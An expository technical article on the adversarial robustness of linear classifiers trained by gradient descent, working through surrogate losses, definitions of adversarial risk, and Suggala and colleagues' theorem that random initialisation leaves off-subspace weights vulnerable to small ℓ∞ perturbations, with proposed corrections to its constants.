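# Adversarial robustness of linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on convex surrogate losses

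## Linear classifiers, surrogate losses and adversarial risk

A linear classifier assigns an input to one of two classes using the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Logistic regression and the support vector machine are the best-known examples. The usual training method is gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that most reduces a loss on the training data. Adversarial robustness is separate from accuracy. A classifier is robust to perturbations of a given size if no perturbation of that size makes it misclassify a typical input, even when chosen by someone who knows all the weights.

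Research on adversarial robustness grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a school bus and a neural network labelled it an ostrich. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis on the theory of such attacks, traces the problem back to work on spam filters from 2004 onwards. It also distinguishes evasion, where the adversary alters inputs at test time without changing the trained weights, from poisoning, where the adversary tampers with the training data.

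Deep networks could be fragile for many reasons, so linear classifiers make it easier to study whether training that reaches the best possible accuracy can still return a fragile classifier. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) proved in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that random initialization can cause this when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace of the input space. The meaning of this result depends on the loss, the way perturbations are measured, and the definition of adversarial error, on which the literature disagrees.

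### The classifier and its training

An input x is a vector of d real numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weight vector w computes the score w·x and predicts sign(w·x). The product y(w·x), called the functional margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over the data distribution is the ordinary error rate. Minimising it directly is intractable for many classes of functions, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, point out. It is also a step function, flat on both sides of zero, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore minimise a convex surrogate loss φ(z), where z is the functional margin. Three are standard:

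| Loss | Formula | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 (a tie counts as an error) | 1 if z ≤ 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Because the score is linear in w, the average of any of these surrogates over the training set is a convex function of w, so every local minimum is global. The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. The logistic and exponential losses stay positive at every margin, so even correctly classified inputs still contribute to the gradient.

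The minimiser of the surrogate φ might have the wrong sign at some inputs. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated when this cannot happen. Let p be the probability that y = +1 given x. The loss is calibrated if, for every p ≠ 1/2, forcing the score to the less likely sign strictly raises the lowest achievable expected loss. For example, under the exponential loss with p = 0.7, the expected loss at score a is 0.7e^(−a) + 0.3e^(a). Its minimum is about 0.917, at a = ½ log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42. If the score cannot be positive, the best choice is a = 0, where the expected loss is 1. The minimum also rises for every other p ≠ 1/2, so the exponential loss is calibrated. A convex loss is calibrated if its slope at zero is negative, as it is for all three surrogates in the table.

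Calibration also comes with a rate. Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess 0-1 error by a function of the excess surrogate loss. For the exponential loss, their construction gives

1 − √(1 − θ²) ≤ excess exponential loss,

where θ is the gap between the classifier's error and the best possible error. An exponential loss within 0.005 of its minimum thus guarantees an error rate within ten percentage points of the best. The minimum in this bound runs over all measurable functions, not just linear ones, and the guarantee is only about unaltered inputs. The corresponding guarantee fails in general for the adversarial version of the 0-1 loss, as Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, notes. So a surrogate can do everything calibration promises and still leave a fragile classifier behind.

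Gradient descent on n training examples, with step size η, repeats the update

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/n) Σᵢ φ′(yᵢ w(t)·xᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ.

The slope φ′ is negative or zero, so at each step every training input adds a non-negative multiple of yᵢxᵢ to the weights. Under the logistic and exponential losses, this multiple is largest for inputs with small or negative margins. The starting vector w(0) has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, the initialisation scale. Every update is a weighted sum of training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction orthogonal to all of them. The proof of the fragility theorem depends on this fact.

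### The distance from one input to the decision boundary

Suppose an adversary may add to x any vector δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, in some chosen norm. The score then changes by w·δ. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value of w·z over all vectors z with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. The worst allowed perturbation therefore lowers the functional margin by exactly ε times the dual norm:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y w·(x + δ) = y w·x − ε‖w‖∗.

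For ℓ2 perturbations, which have bounded Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ itself, and the worst perturbation of a correctly classified input points straight at the boundary. For ℓ∞ perturbations the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε independently. The best attack uses the full ε in each coordinate, with whichever sign hurts, and the total damage is ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁. In either case the margin reaches zero when ε equals

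|w·x| / ‖w‖∗,

and this is the distance from x to the decision boundary. For a correctly classified input it is the geometric margin. Doubling w doubles the functional margin and leaves the geometric margin and all predictions as they were. A surrogate loss can therefore fall during training merely because w has grown longer, with no gain in robustness at all.

For example, let w = (1, 2, −2), x = (1, 1, 0) and y = +1. The score is 3. Since ‖w‖₂ = 3 and ‖w‖₁ = 5, the boundary is at ℓ2 distance 1 and ℓ∞ distance 0.6 from x. The ℓ2 attack is δ = (−1/3, −2/3, 2/3) and the ℓ∞ attack is δ = (−0.6, −0.6, 0.6). Each reduces the score to zero, and scaling either one up slightly flips the prediction.

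If the third weight is set to zero, the score on x is still 3, because the third coordinate of x is zero. But the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of the weights drop to √5 ≈ 2.24 and 3, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances from x to the decision boundary rise to 1.34 and 1. The third weight had reduced the ℓ∞ distance by 40% without affecting the prediction for x.

The ℓ1 norm of a weight vector is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm and can be up to √d times as large, which happens when all weights have the same magnitude. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d is 784, so the ℓ∞ distance can be as little as 1/28 of the ℓ2 distance. That factor alone does not make ℓ∞ attacks more dangerous, because the same ε allows a larger perturbation under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. Changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 28ε.

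### Two definitions of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes the classifier's prediction wrong. Definitions differ on what counts as "wrong" for a perturbed input.

The more common definition holds the label y fixed throughout the ball of radius ε around x. An input counts as an error if some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives sign(w·(x + δ)) ≠ y. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* calls this constant-in-the-ball robustness. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, use it under the name robust risk. For a linear classifier it reduces to a condition on the functional margin:

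label-based adversarial risk = P(y w·x ≤ ε‖w‖∗).

Since δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation, the robust loss includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) splits the robust loss into an error region, where the prediction on x is wrong, and a margin area, where x lies within ε of the decision boundary.

Suggala and colleagues object that the true label may itself change inside the ball. If someone alters a handwritten digit until people read it as a different digit, a classifier that follows the change has done nothing wrong. Their definition brings in a reference classifier g, the rule that says what the true label of a perturbed input is; for images it would be human vision. A perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is adversarial only if all of these hold:

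- the classifier agreed with the reference before the change, sign(w·x) = g(x);
- the reference keeps its answer, g(x + δ) = g(x);
- the classifier does not, sign(w·(x + δ)) ≠ g(x).

The reference-based adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. It excludes inputs on which the classifier and the reference already disagree, because those count as ordinary error.

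The label-based and reference-based definitions give different results for a point in the three-coordinate example. Let the trained weights be (1, 2, 0), let the reference be the sign of the same score, and keep x = (1, 1, 0) with y = +1. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 1.2 can choose δ = (−1.2, −1.2, 0), which reduces the score from 3 to −0.6. This makes x an adversarial error under the label-based definition but not under the reference-based one, because the reference also changes sign at x + δ. A classifier identical to the reference has zero reference-based risk at every ε, while its label-based risk grows with ε whenever the data come close to the boundary.

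If the label always equals g(x) and no input lies within ε of a change in g, the label-based risk equals the ordinary error plus the reference-based risk. It is unclear whether real data meet this condition. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, violates it for ℓ∞ perturbations larger than those in common use, and they leave the question open for perturbations of the usual size.

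The choice of definition also affects conclusions about training. Suggala and colleagues built a two-dimensional data set from two squares, each at distance 1 from the line between them, and flipped 30% of the labels in each square at random. They then trained linear classifiers on a weighted sum of ordinary and label-based adversarial loss. The ordinary error stayed at 30%, the lowest possible, up to ε = 1, but could rise beyond that when the adversarial term had a large weight. They proved that under the reference-based definition, with a best-possible classifier as the reference, this conflict between ordinary and adversarial loss does not arise over the set of all measurable classifiers.

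The reference-based definition also has drawbacks. A classifier that always answers +1 has zero reference-based risk because its answer never changes, so this risk means little unless it is read alongside the ordinary error. The definition also requires the value of g at points where there are no data. When the data lie only in a subspace, they do not determine the true label of an input perturbed out of it, so someone has to stipulate that label.

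Other definitions of adversarial risk are in use. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) group them by what the prediction on the perturbed input is compared with: the prediction on the original input, the true label of the original, or the true label of the perturbed input. They favour the last, which also counts an error when the perturbation changes the true label but the classifier's prediction stays the same. The definition of Suggala and colleagues does not count such errors. For one family of Boolean rules on uniformly distributed inputs, Diochnos and colleagues found that the three comparisons led to significantly different bounds, so "adversarial risk" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

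### Closed-form errors in a two-class Gaussian model

A simple model of the data makes both the ordinary error and the label-based adversarial risk computable. Each label has probability 1/2, and given the label,

x | y ~ N(y w∗, σ²I).

The two classes are spherical Gaussians of equal spread σ, centred at w∗ and −w∗. (Here w∗ is a vector, the mean of one class, while ‖w‖∗ denotes the dual norm of w.) Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, credit the model's use in this field to Schmidt and colleagues (2018). Suggala and colleagues use the most accurate possible classifier, sign(w∗·x), as their reference.

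To find the error of an arbitrary w, write x = y w∗ + z with z ~ N(0, σ²I). The functional margin is then y w·x = w·w∗ + y w·z, a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean w·w∗ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The prediction is wrong when this falls to zero or below, so

standard error = Φ(−w·w∗ / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, so it succeeds whenever the margin is at most ε‖w‖₁:

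label-based adversarial risk = Φ((ε‖w‖₁ − w·w∗) / (σ‖w‖₂)).

Adversarial risk is the total error under attack, including inputs that were misclassified before the attack. Subtracting the standard error leaves the error that the adversary adds. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) treats these two parts separately for Gaussian classes and argues that their sum must be low for a classifier to be useful.

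For an attack bounded in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces ‖w‖₁. Under ℓ2 attack the ratio becomes ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₂ = 1, so the attack adds ε/σ inside Φ for every direction of w, and the most accurate direction is also the most robust. Dobriban and colleagues proved that for balanced classes no other classifier, linear or not, is more robust than this one as long as ε is smaller than ‖w∗‖₂, and that the most accurate classifier is no longer the most robust when one class is more common than the other. Under ℓ∞ attack the penalty depends on ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is largest when a classifier spreads its weight evenly over many coordinates.

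The first two rows below come from putting w∗ = (1, 2, 0) and σ = 1 into the formulas. The last two rows use the same model, except that the noise affects only the first two coordinates, so the third is always zero and the data lie in a plane. The third weight then does not affect the spread of the margin, so √(w₁² + w₂²) replaces ‖w‖₂ in both denominators.

| Weights | Noise in | Standard error | Label-based risk, ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | Label-based risk, ℓ∞, ε = 1 |
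|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | all three coordinates | 1.3% | 5.9% | 18.6% |
| (1, 2, −2) | all three coordinates | 4.8% | 20.2% | 50% |
| (1, 2, 0) | first two only | 1.3% | 5.9% | 18.6% |
| (1, 2, −2) | first two only | 1.3% | 13.2% | 50% |

The superfluous weight of −2 lowers accuracy when the noise fills the whole space, and training on enough data would tend to remove it. If the data lie in a plane, however, the two weight vectors make identical predictions on every input that can occur, so measuring accuracy cannot distinguish them.

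The reference-based definition separates the two vectors even more sharply. If (1, 2, 0) is the reference, its risk is zero. For (1, 2, −2), an ℓ∞ adversary can lower the margin by up to 5ε, and can reach the boundary without changing the sign of the reference's score. An input is therefore vulnerable if its score is smaller than 5ε in absolute value. This is true of 13.1% of inputs at ε = 0.5 and almost exactly half at ε = 1.

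## The theorem on random starting weights

A nonzero weight on a coordinate that is always zero in the data does not affect a linear classifier's accuracy, but it lets an attacker change the score by perturbing that coordinate. Random initialisation puts a nonzero weight on every such coordinate. In Theorem 7 of *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala and colleagues proved that gradient descent leaves these weights at their starting values, and that together they can make almost every input vulnerable to a tiny ℓ∞ perturbation.

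The setting is the two-class Gaussian model with noise in only k of the d coordinates:

x | y ~ N(y w∗, σ²D),

where D is a diagonal matrix whose first k entries are 1 and whose other d − k entries are 0. The class mean w∗ is also zero outside the first k coordinates. The last d − k coordinates of every input are therefore exactly zero, and the data subspace consists of the first k coordinate directions. The reference classifier is again sign(w∗·x).

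A linear classifier starts from a random Gaussian weight vector with mean zero and covariance I/√(d − k), where I is the identity matrix. Gradient descent then minimises the expected value of a surrogate loss, which may be any convex calibrated loss. The theorem concludes that, with high probability over the random start, gradient descent converges to a classifier with zero standard risk whose reference-based adversarial risk is at least 0.95 under ℓ∞ perturbations of size

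ε ≥ 2‖w∗‖₂² / √(d − k).

For example, if ‖w∗‖₂ = 2 and the data leave 10,000 coordinates unused, an ε of 0.08 is enough. If σ = 1, that is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate the data use. The argument behind the theorem is sound, but the printed constants need correcting.

### What each premise contributes

- The inputs vary in only k coordinates. The gradient is therefore zero in the other d − k, and training cannot change the weights there.
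- The class means lie in the same k coordinates. The reference classifier then ignores the unused coordinates, so no change to them alters the true label. This is the stipulation about inputs off the subspace that the reference-based definition requires.
- The noise is Gaussian with equal spread in each used coordinate. This makes the best classifier linear and gives a closed form for the share of vulnerable inputs. The off-subspace weights would stay fixed under any other distribution on the subspace.
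- The loss is convex and calibrated. For a convex loss, being differentiable at zero with a negative slope there is necessary for calibration as well as sufficient, as *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) restates. Convexity lets gradient descent reach a global minimum, and the negative slope ensures that the minimum points towards w∗ and not away from it.
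- Gradient descent runs to convergence on the expected loss. This erases the random start inside the data subspace, where it would otherwise cost accuracy.
- The starting weights are random. If they were all zero, the off-subspace weights would stay at zero and an attack on the unused coordinates would have no effect.
- The adversary is bounded in ℓ∞. Each of the d − k unused coordinates may change by ε, and the effects add up. At the theorem's threshold the perturbation has Euclidean length ε√(d − k) = 2‖w∗‖₂², which does not shrink as the dimension grows. The perturbation is tiny only when measured coordinate by coordinate.

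### The proof

Write w = (β, α), where β holds the k weights on the data subspace and α the d − k off-subspace weights. The gradient of the expected loss is

E[φ′(y w·x) y x],

an average of inputs, each multiplied by a number. Every input is zero in the last d − k coordinates, so the gradient is zero there too, and α(t) = α(0) at every step t. This holds for any differentiable loss, any step size and any stopping time. It also holds for training on a finite sample, because each sampled input has the same zeros.

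The weights β do change. Since w·x = β·x for every input on the subspace, the expected loss depends on β alone. The distribution of the data is symmetric about the line through w∗, so two choices of β that differ only in the sign of the component perpendicular to w∗ have the same loss. By convexity, their midpoint, which lies on the line, has a loss no greater than theirs. The loss therefore has a minimiser of the form c w∗. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to c at c = 0 is φ′(0)‖w∗‖₂², which is negative, so c must be positive.

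After training, a clean input x has score c w∗·x, so the trained classifier agrees with the reference on every clean input, for any α.

Now let an adversary change only the last d − k coordinates. The best such attack moves the score towards the boundary by ε‖α‖₁. The reference's answer stays the same, because w∗ is zero in all the coordinates that changed. The prediction therefore flips, and the flip counts as an adversarial error, whenever

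c |w∗·x| < ε‖α‖₁.

An adversary who also altered the first k coordinates could succeed on more inputs, so counting only the inputs where altering the other coordinates is enough gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk.

If each entry of α has standard deviation s, its absolute value averages s√(2/π) ≈ 0.80s, so ‖α‖₁ is close to 0.80s(d − k). With 10,000 unused coordinates, the standard deviation of ‖α‖₁ is less than 1% of this value. If s = 1/√(d − k), each weight gets smaller as the dimension grows, but ‖α‖₁ is about 0.80√(d − k) and still grows. With this s, an ε proportional to 1/√(d − k) therefore moves the score by about the same amount in any dimension.

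A single unused coordinate does little harm. With w∗ = (1, 2, 0), σ = 1 and starting weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.4), gradient descent on the exponential loss converges to (1, 2, 0.4). A typical clean score is 5 in absolute value, so an attack through the third coordinate alone would need ε = 12.5 to cancel it. With 10,000 unused coordinates and starting weights of standard deviation 0.01, ‖α‖₁ is about 80, and an attack through those coordinates would need an ε of only about 0.06.

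### The case ‖w∗‖ = 2, σ = 1

With these values the reference's functional margin, y w∗·x, is Gaussian with mean ‖w∗‖₂² = 4 and standard deviation σ‖w∗‖₂ = 2. Suppose that c = 1 and that the attack moves the score by 2‖w∗‖₂² = 8. Suggala and colleagues' bound is the probability that the margin lies between 0 and 8, within two standard deviations of its mean:

2Φ(2) − 1 = 0.954.

The 0.95 in the theorem comes from this calculation. That figure excludes the 2.3% of inputs with a negative margin, on which the trained classifier and the reference both disagree with the label. The reference-based definition requires only that the two classifiers agree before the attack, so those inputs also count if the attack can flip them. Nearly all of them have scores well within the range that the attack can flip. Including them gives Φ(2) − Φ(−6) = 0.977. The label-based adversarial risk under the same attack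 is Φ(2), which is also 0.977.

The figure depends on how far apart the classes are. With ‖w∗‖₂ = 1 and σ = 1, an attack that moves the score by 2‖w∗‖₂² flips the inputs with margins between −2 and 2. These are 0.840 of all inputs, compared with the bound 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.683. Well-separated classes are the most fragile because their scores cluster more tightly, relative to their size, around ±‖w∗‖₂², so a perturbation large enough to flip a typical input flips almost all of them.

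### Corrections to the printed statement

The "zero standard risk" in the theorem must mean zero excess risk, the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest possible error. The error itself cannot be zero because the two Gaussian classes overlap, and even the best classifier is wrong with probability Φ(−‖w∗‖₂/σ), about 2.3% in the example. The theorem's point still holds, since gradient descent brings the excess risk to zero and the trained classifier is therefore as accurate as any other.

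A second problem is that the theorem gives the starting weights a variance of 1/√(d − k), but the norms in its proof fit a variance of 1/(d − k). Confusing the standard deviation with the variance would explain the mismatch, since a standard deviation of 1/√(d − k) corresponds to a variance of 1/(d − k).

The two variances lead to different constants. With variance 1/(d − k), the average of ‖α‖₁ is 0.80√(d − k) rather than √(d − k). At the theorem's threshold, the attack therefore moves the score by about 1.6‖w∗‖₂², less than the 2‖w∗‖₂² that the bound requires. In the example with c = 1, an attack on the unused coordinates flips 88% of inputs. The constant 2 in the threshold has to rise to about 2.28 to flip 95% of them, and to 2.51 to shift the score by the full 2‖w∗‖₂².

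With the printed variance of 1/√(d − k), the off-subspace weights are larger by a factor of (d − k)^(1/4), which is 10 for 10,000 unused coordinates. The attack at the theorem's threshold then moves the score by about 16‖w∗‖₂² and flips practically every input. In that case, a constant of 0.25 would be enough instead of 2.

The constant also depends on the loss, through the length of the limit c w∗. A limit of exactly w∗ is right for exponential loss when σ = 1. For the Gaussian model, the logarithm of the odds that an input has label +1 is

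log [P(y = +1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x)] = 2 w∗·x / σ².

Expected logistic loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds, and expected exponential loss is lowest when it equals half the log-odds, as the calculations in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) confirm. β therefore goes to 2w∗/σ² under logistic loss and to w∗/σ² under exponential loss. The predictions on clean inputs are identical, but every clean score is twice as large under logistic loss. Because the off-subspace weights are the same, the attack must also be twice as large under logistic loss.

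For other losses, c solves a one-dimensional minimisation problem. For example, the squared loss (1 − z)² has c = 1/(‖w∗‖₂² + σ²). The table gives the results for ‖w∗‖₂ = 2, σ = 1 and a starting variance of 1/(d − k), when d − k is large and the adversary changes only the unused coordinates. The perturbation size is ε = C‖w∗‖₂²/√(d − k), and the printed theorem has C = 2.

| Loss | Limit on the data subspace | C needed to flip 97.7% of inputs | Share flipped at C = 2 |
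|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.2 w∗ | 0.50 | nearly 100% |
| Exponential | w∗ | 2.51 | 88% |
| Hinge | 1.17 w∗ | 2.93 | 77% |
| Logistic | 2 w∗ | 5.01 | 34% |

With this variance, the printed threshold does not guarantee an adversarial risk of 0.95 for three of the four losses. No other fixed constant would work for every convex calibrated loss. Replacing φ(z) with φ(z/10) keeps a loss convex and calibrated but makes the limit ten times as long, so the attack must be ten times as large.

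With the printed variance, the conclusion holds for each of these losses once d − k is large enough, but how large depends on the loss. In the example, the average shift reaches the required level at about 40 unused coordinates for logistic loss and at about 400,000 for logistic loss with its argument divided by 10.

These corrections change the numbers but not the mechanism. For any fixed loss and either variance, the ε needed to flip nearly all inputs still goes to zero as the number of unused coordinates grows.

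### Noise in every dimension

Suggala and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that, for Gaussian classes with noise in all d coordinates, a linear classifier can have close to the best possible accuracy and still have high adversarial risk.

For example, keep ‖w∗‖₂ = 2 and σ = 1, and suppose w∗ is zero in 10,000 coordinates, which now carry noise like the others. Add a weight of 0.01 in each of them. The added weights have Euclidean length 1, so the length of w rises from 2 to √5, and the error rises from Φ(−2) = 2.3% to Φ(−4/√5) = 3.7%. An adversary who changes each of the 10,000 coordinates by 0.09 moves the score by 0.09 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 9. This flips about 96% of inputs without changing the reference's answer on any of them. The added weights lower accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points because each contributes little noise to the score and the contributions largely cancel on ordinary inputs,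 whereas the adversary makes them all shift the score in the same direction.

However, Theorem 6 is about which classifiers exist and does not show that gradient descent stops at a fragile one. When a coordinate carries noise, a superfluous weight on it adds noise to the functional margin. This raises the expected value of a convex loss, so gradient descent moves the weight towards zero. For logistic loss and Gaussian classes with mean μ and any invertible covariance Σ, *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) shows that the minimiser of the expected loss is a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. With equal noise in every coordinate, this is a multiple of w∗ and has no superfluous weights. In that case, gradient descent run to convergence on the expected loss ends at a classifier that makes the same predictions as the reference, so its reference-based adversarial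 risk is zero at every ε.

Training on a finite sample would leave some estimation error in those 10,000 weights, so too little data could still produce a fragile classifier. That cause would differ from the one in Theorem 7, where even unlimited data cannot correct the weights.

### Subspaces that do not line up with the coordinates

Real data can lie in a subspace without any coordinate always being zero. For example, the pixels of an image might all vary while still satisfying linear equations. The off-subspace weights α are then the part of w perpendicular to the data subspace. Gradient descent still cannot change them, because each update is a weighted sum of inputs and so has no perpendicular part.

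Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, reduce the general case to the aligned one by rotating the input space so that the data subspace lies along the first coordinates. Gaussian starting weights with equal variances have the same distribution after the rotation. The paper applies this to the first-layer weights of a two-layer network, where the same invariance holds under both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent.

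The rotation preserves Euclidean lengths but not the ℓ∞ bound, so the constants of Theorem 7 do not carry over. The adversary wants a perturbation that stays perpendicular to the data subspace, so that the reference's answer cannot change, and that changes no coordinate by more than ε. Choosing every sign independently usually breaks the first condition. A perturbation along α itself, scaled until its largest entry is ε, satisfies both conditions and moves the score by

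ε‖α‖₂² / ‖α‖∞,

where ‖α‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of α. For d = 10,000 and a small data subspace, the largest entry is typically about 4s, so this attack moves the score by about 0.25 εs(d − k), compared with 0.80 εs(d − k) in the aligned case. It needs an ε roughly three times as large. A cleverer perturbation may do better, but even this one keeps the fragility of Theorem 7 up to a factor that grows very slowly with the dimension.

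### Which optimisers keep α fixed

The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the same argument works for some other optimisers that practitioners often use. Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a few randomly chosen inputs, so the gradient still lies in the data subspace. Momentum methods add to each step a fraction of the previous one, which is also a combination of inputs. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) show in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that any method that starts in the span of the inputs and only combines gradients and earlier weight vectors linearly never leaves that span. From a random start, the difference w(t) − w(0) stays in the span for all these methods by the same reasoning, so α keeps its initial value.

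Adaptive methods such as Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of its past size. In the exact setting of Theorem 7 this makes no difference, because the gradient in an unused coordinate is always zero, and a small positive constant in the denominator ensures that it stays zero after the division. Adam would keep α fixed there, as it would for image pixels that are black in every training image.

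When the subspace is not aligned with the coordinate axes, the rescaling can push the weights out of it. Suppose the inputs are three-dimensional and satisfy x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0, so they are all perpendicular to the unit vector (1, −2, 1)/√6. Training starts from zero weights, and the first input is (3, 1, −1), with label +1. Gradient descent takes a step along (3, 1, −1), which stays in the subspace. Sign gradient descent, a simplified model of Adam that replaces each coordinate of the gradient with its sign, takes a step along (1, 1, −1). This vector has a component of −2/√6 along (1, −2, 1)/√6, so a step of size η moves the weights about 0.82η perpendicular to the subspace.

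Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, studied this subspace. They described each input by the strengths of three wave patterns, from low to high frequency, and gave the highest-frequency pattern zero strength in all the data. They used a linear model with squared loss on real-valued targets, and defined adversarial risk as the expected loss under the worst ℓ2 perturbation. For a model that fits the targets exactly, this risk equals ε²‖w‖₂²/2, so any weight on the unused pattern increases it.

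They proved that gradient descent leaves the weight on the unused pattern at its random starting value. They then trained models from the same start, with true pattern weights of 5, 10 and 0 and an initial weight of 0.02 on the unused pattern. All the optimisers brought the ordinary loss close to zero, but the adversarial risk after sign gradient descent was 1.146 times the risk after gradient descent, within their predicted range of 1.04 to 1.15. Since ‖w‖₂² is about 125 for the gradient descent solution, this ratio implies a weight of about 4.3 on the unused pattern, about 200 times its starting value. Adam and RMSProp also ended with higher adversarial risk than gradient descent, and Adam's path on the two patterns present in the data closely resembled that of sign gradient descent.

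Ma and colleagues suggest starting at zero as a simple fix for gradient descent, which can only keep the off-subspace weights it started with. This is not a complete fix for adaptive methods, because they can create off-subspace weights during training.

Not all adaptive methods behave this way. In *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020) split the weights into parts inside and outside the span of the inputs and studied updates that multiply the gradient by a matrix. If the matrix maps the span into itself, the outside part keeps its starting value. Full-matrix AdaGrad, which builds its matrix from whole past gradients rather than coordinate by coordinate, meets this condition. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) also proves that full-matrix AdaGrad started from zero stays in the span,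 and that the more common diagonal version need not reach the solution of smallest Euclidean norm.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues isolates the effect of leaving the span. With 10 training examples in 50 dimensions, gradient descent ended at a distance of 9.08 from the true weights and had a test error of 81.56. Diagonal AdaGrad ended at 8.92, with a test error of 76.94. When they projected AdaGrad's rescaling onto the span of the inputs, the distance was again 9.08 and the error was 81.65. Leaving the span improved accuracy here but slightly reduced it with 40 examples. The test inputs varied in all 50 dimensions, unlike those in Theorem 7, so the weights outside the span affected accuracy as well as robustness.

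An explicit ℓ2 penalty removes the off-subspace weights. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖₂² to the loss makes each gradient descent step multiply α by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, α falls to 37% of its starting size after 1,000 steps and to 0.7% after 5,000. For penalised linear regression, Shah and colleagues proved that the off-subspace weights also vanish under adaptive methods whose matrices are positive definite, if the step size is small enough. Ma and colleagues warn that such a penalty can bias the solution. In the Gaussian model of Theorem 7, the penalty only shortens the limit c w∗, because it is the same in every direction, so predictions on clean inputs do not change.

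## How initialisation scale and dimension set the size of a successful attack

Gradient descent leaves the off-subspace weights α at their random starting values, so their size depends only on the initialisation scale s and the number of off-subspace dimensions, m = d − k. The ℓ1 norm of α is about 0.80s per dimension, as in the proof of Theorem 7, and the square of each entry averages s². The two norms are therefore

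‖α‖₁ ≈ 0.80·s·m and ‖α‖₂ ≈ s√m.

The norms for individual random starts are close to these values. Even at m = 100, the standard deviation of either norm is only 7 to 8% of its mean.

Take a correctly classified input with functional margin M, and suppose, as in Theorem 7, that the off-subspace dimensions are coordinates that are always zero in the data. An ℓ∞ attack on those coordinates lowers the margin by ε‖α‖₁, and an ℓ2 attack along α lowers it by ε‖α‖₂. The margin reaches zero at

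ε = M / (0.80·s·m) for ℓ∞, and ε = M / (s√m) for ℓ2.

The table gives these sizes for M = 4, the typical margin in the earlier example with ‖w∗‖₂ = 2, σ = 1 and exponential loss. Suggala and colleagues print the scale m^(−1/4) in Theorem 7, but m^(−1/2) fits their proof.

| Initialisation scale s | Attack | m = 100 | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m^(−1/4) | ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.0050 | 0.00016 |
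| m^(−1/4) | ℓ2 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| m^(−1/2) | ℓ∞ | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| m^(−1/2) | ℓ2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/m | ℓ∞ | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1/m | ℓ2 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |

At s = m^(−1/2), the size of a successful ℓ∞ attack shrinks from 0.50 to 0.005 as m grows from 100 to a million, while the size of a successful ℓ2 attack stays at 4. To stop the attack from shrinking with dimension, s must fall at least as fast as 1/m for ℓ∞ and 1/√m for ℓ2. Kaiming initialisation, a common default for neural networks, has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√d. When the data occupy few of the d dimensions, this is close to s = m^(−1/2), so the default is small enough to stop ℓ2 attacks from shrinking with dimension, but not ℓ∞ attacks.

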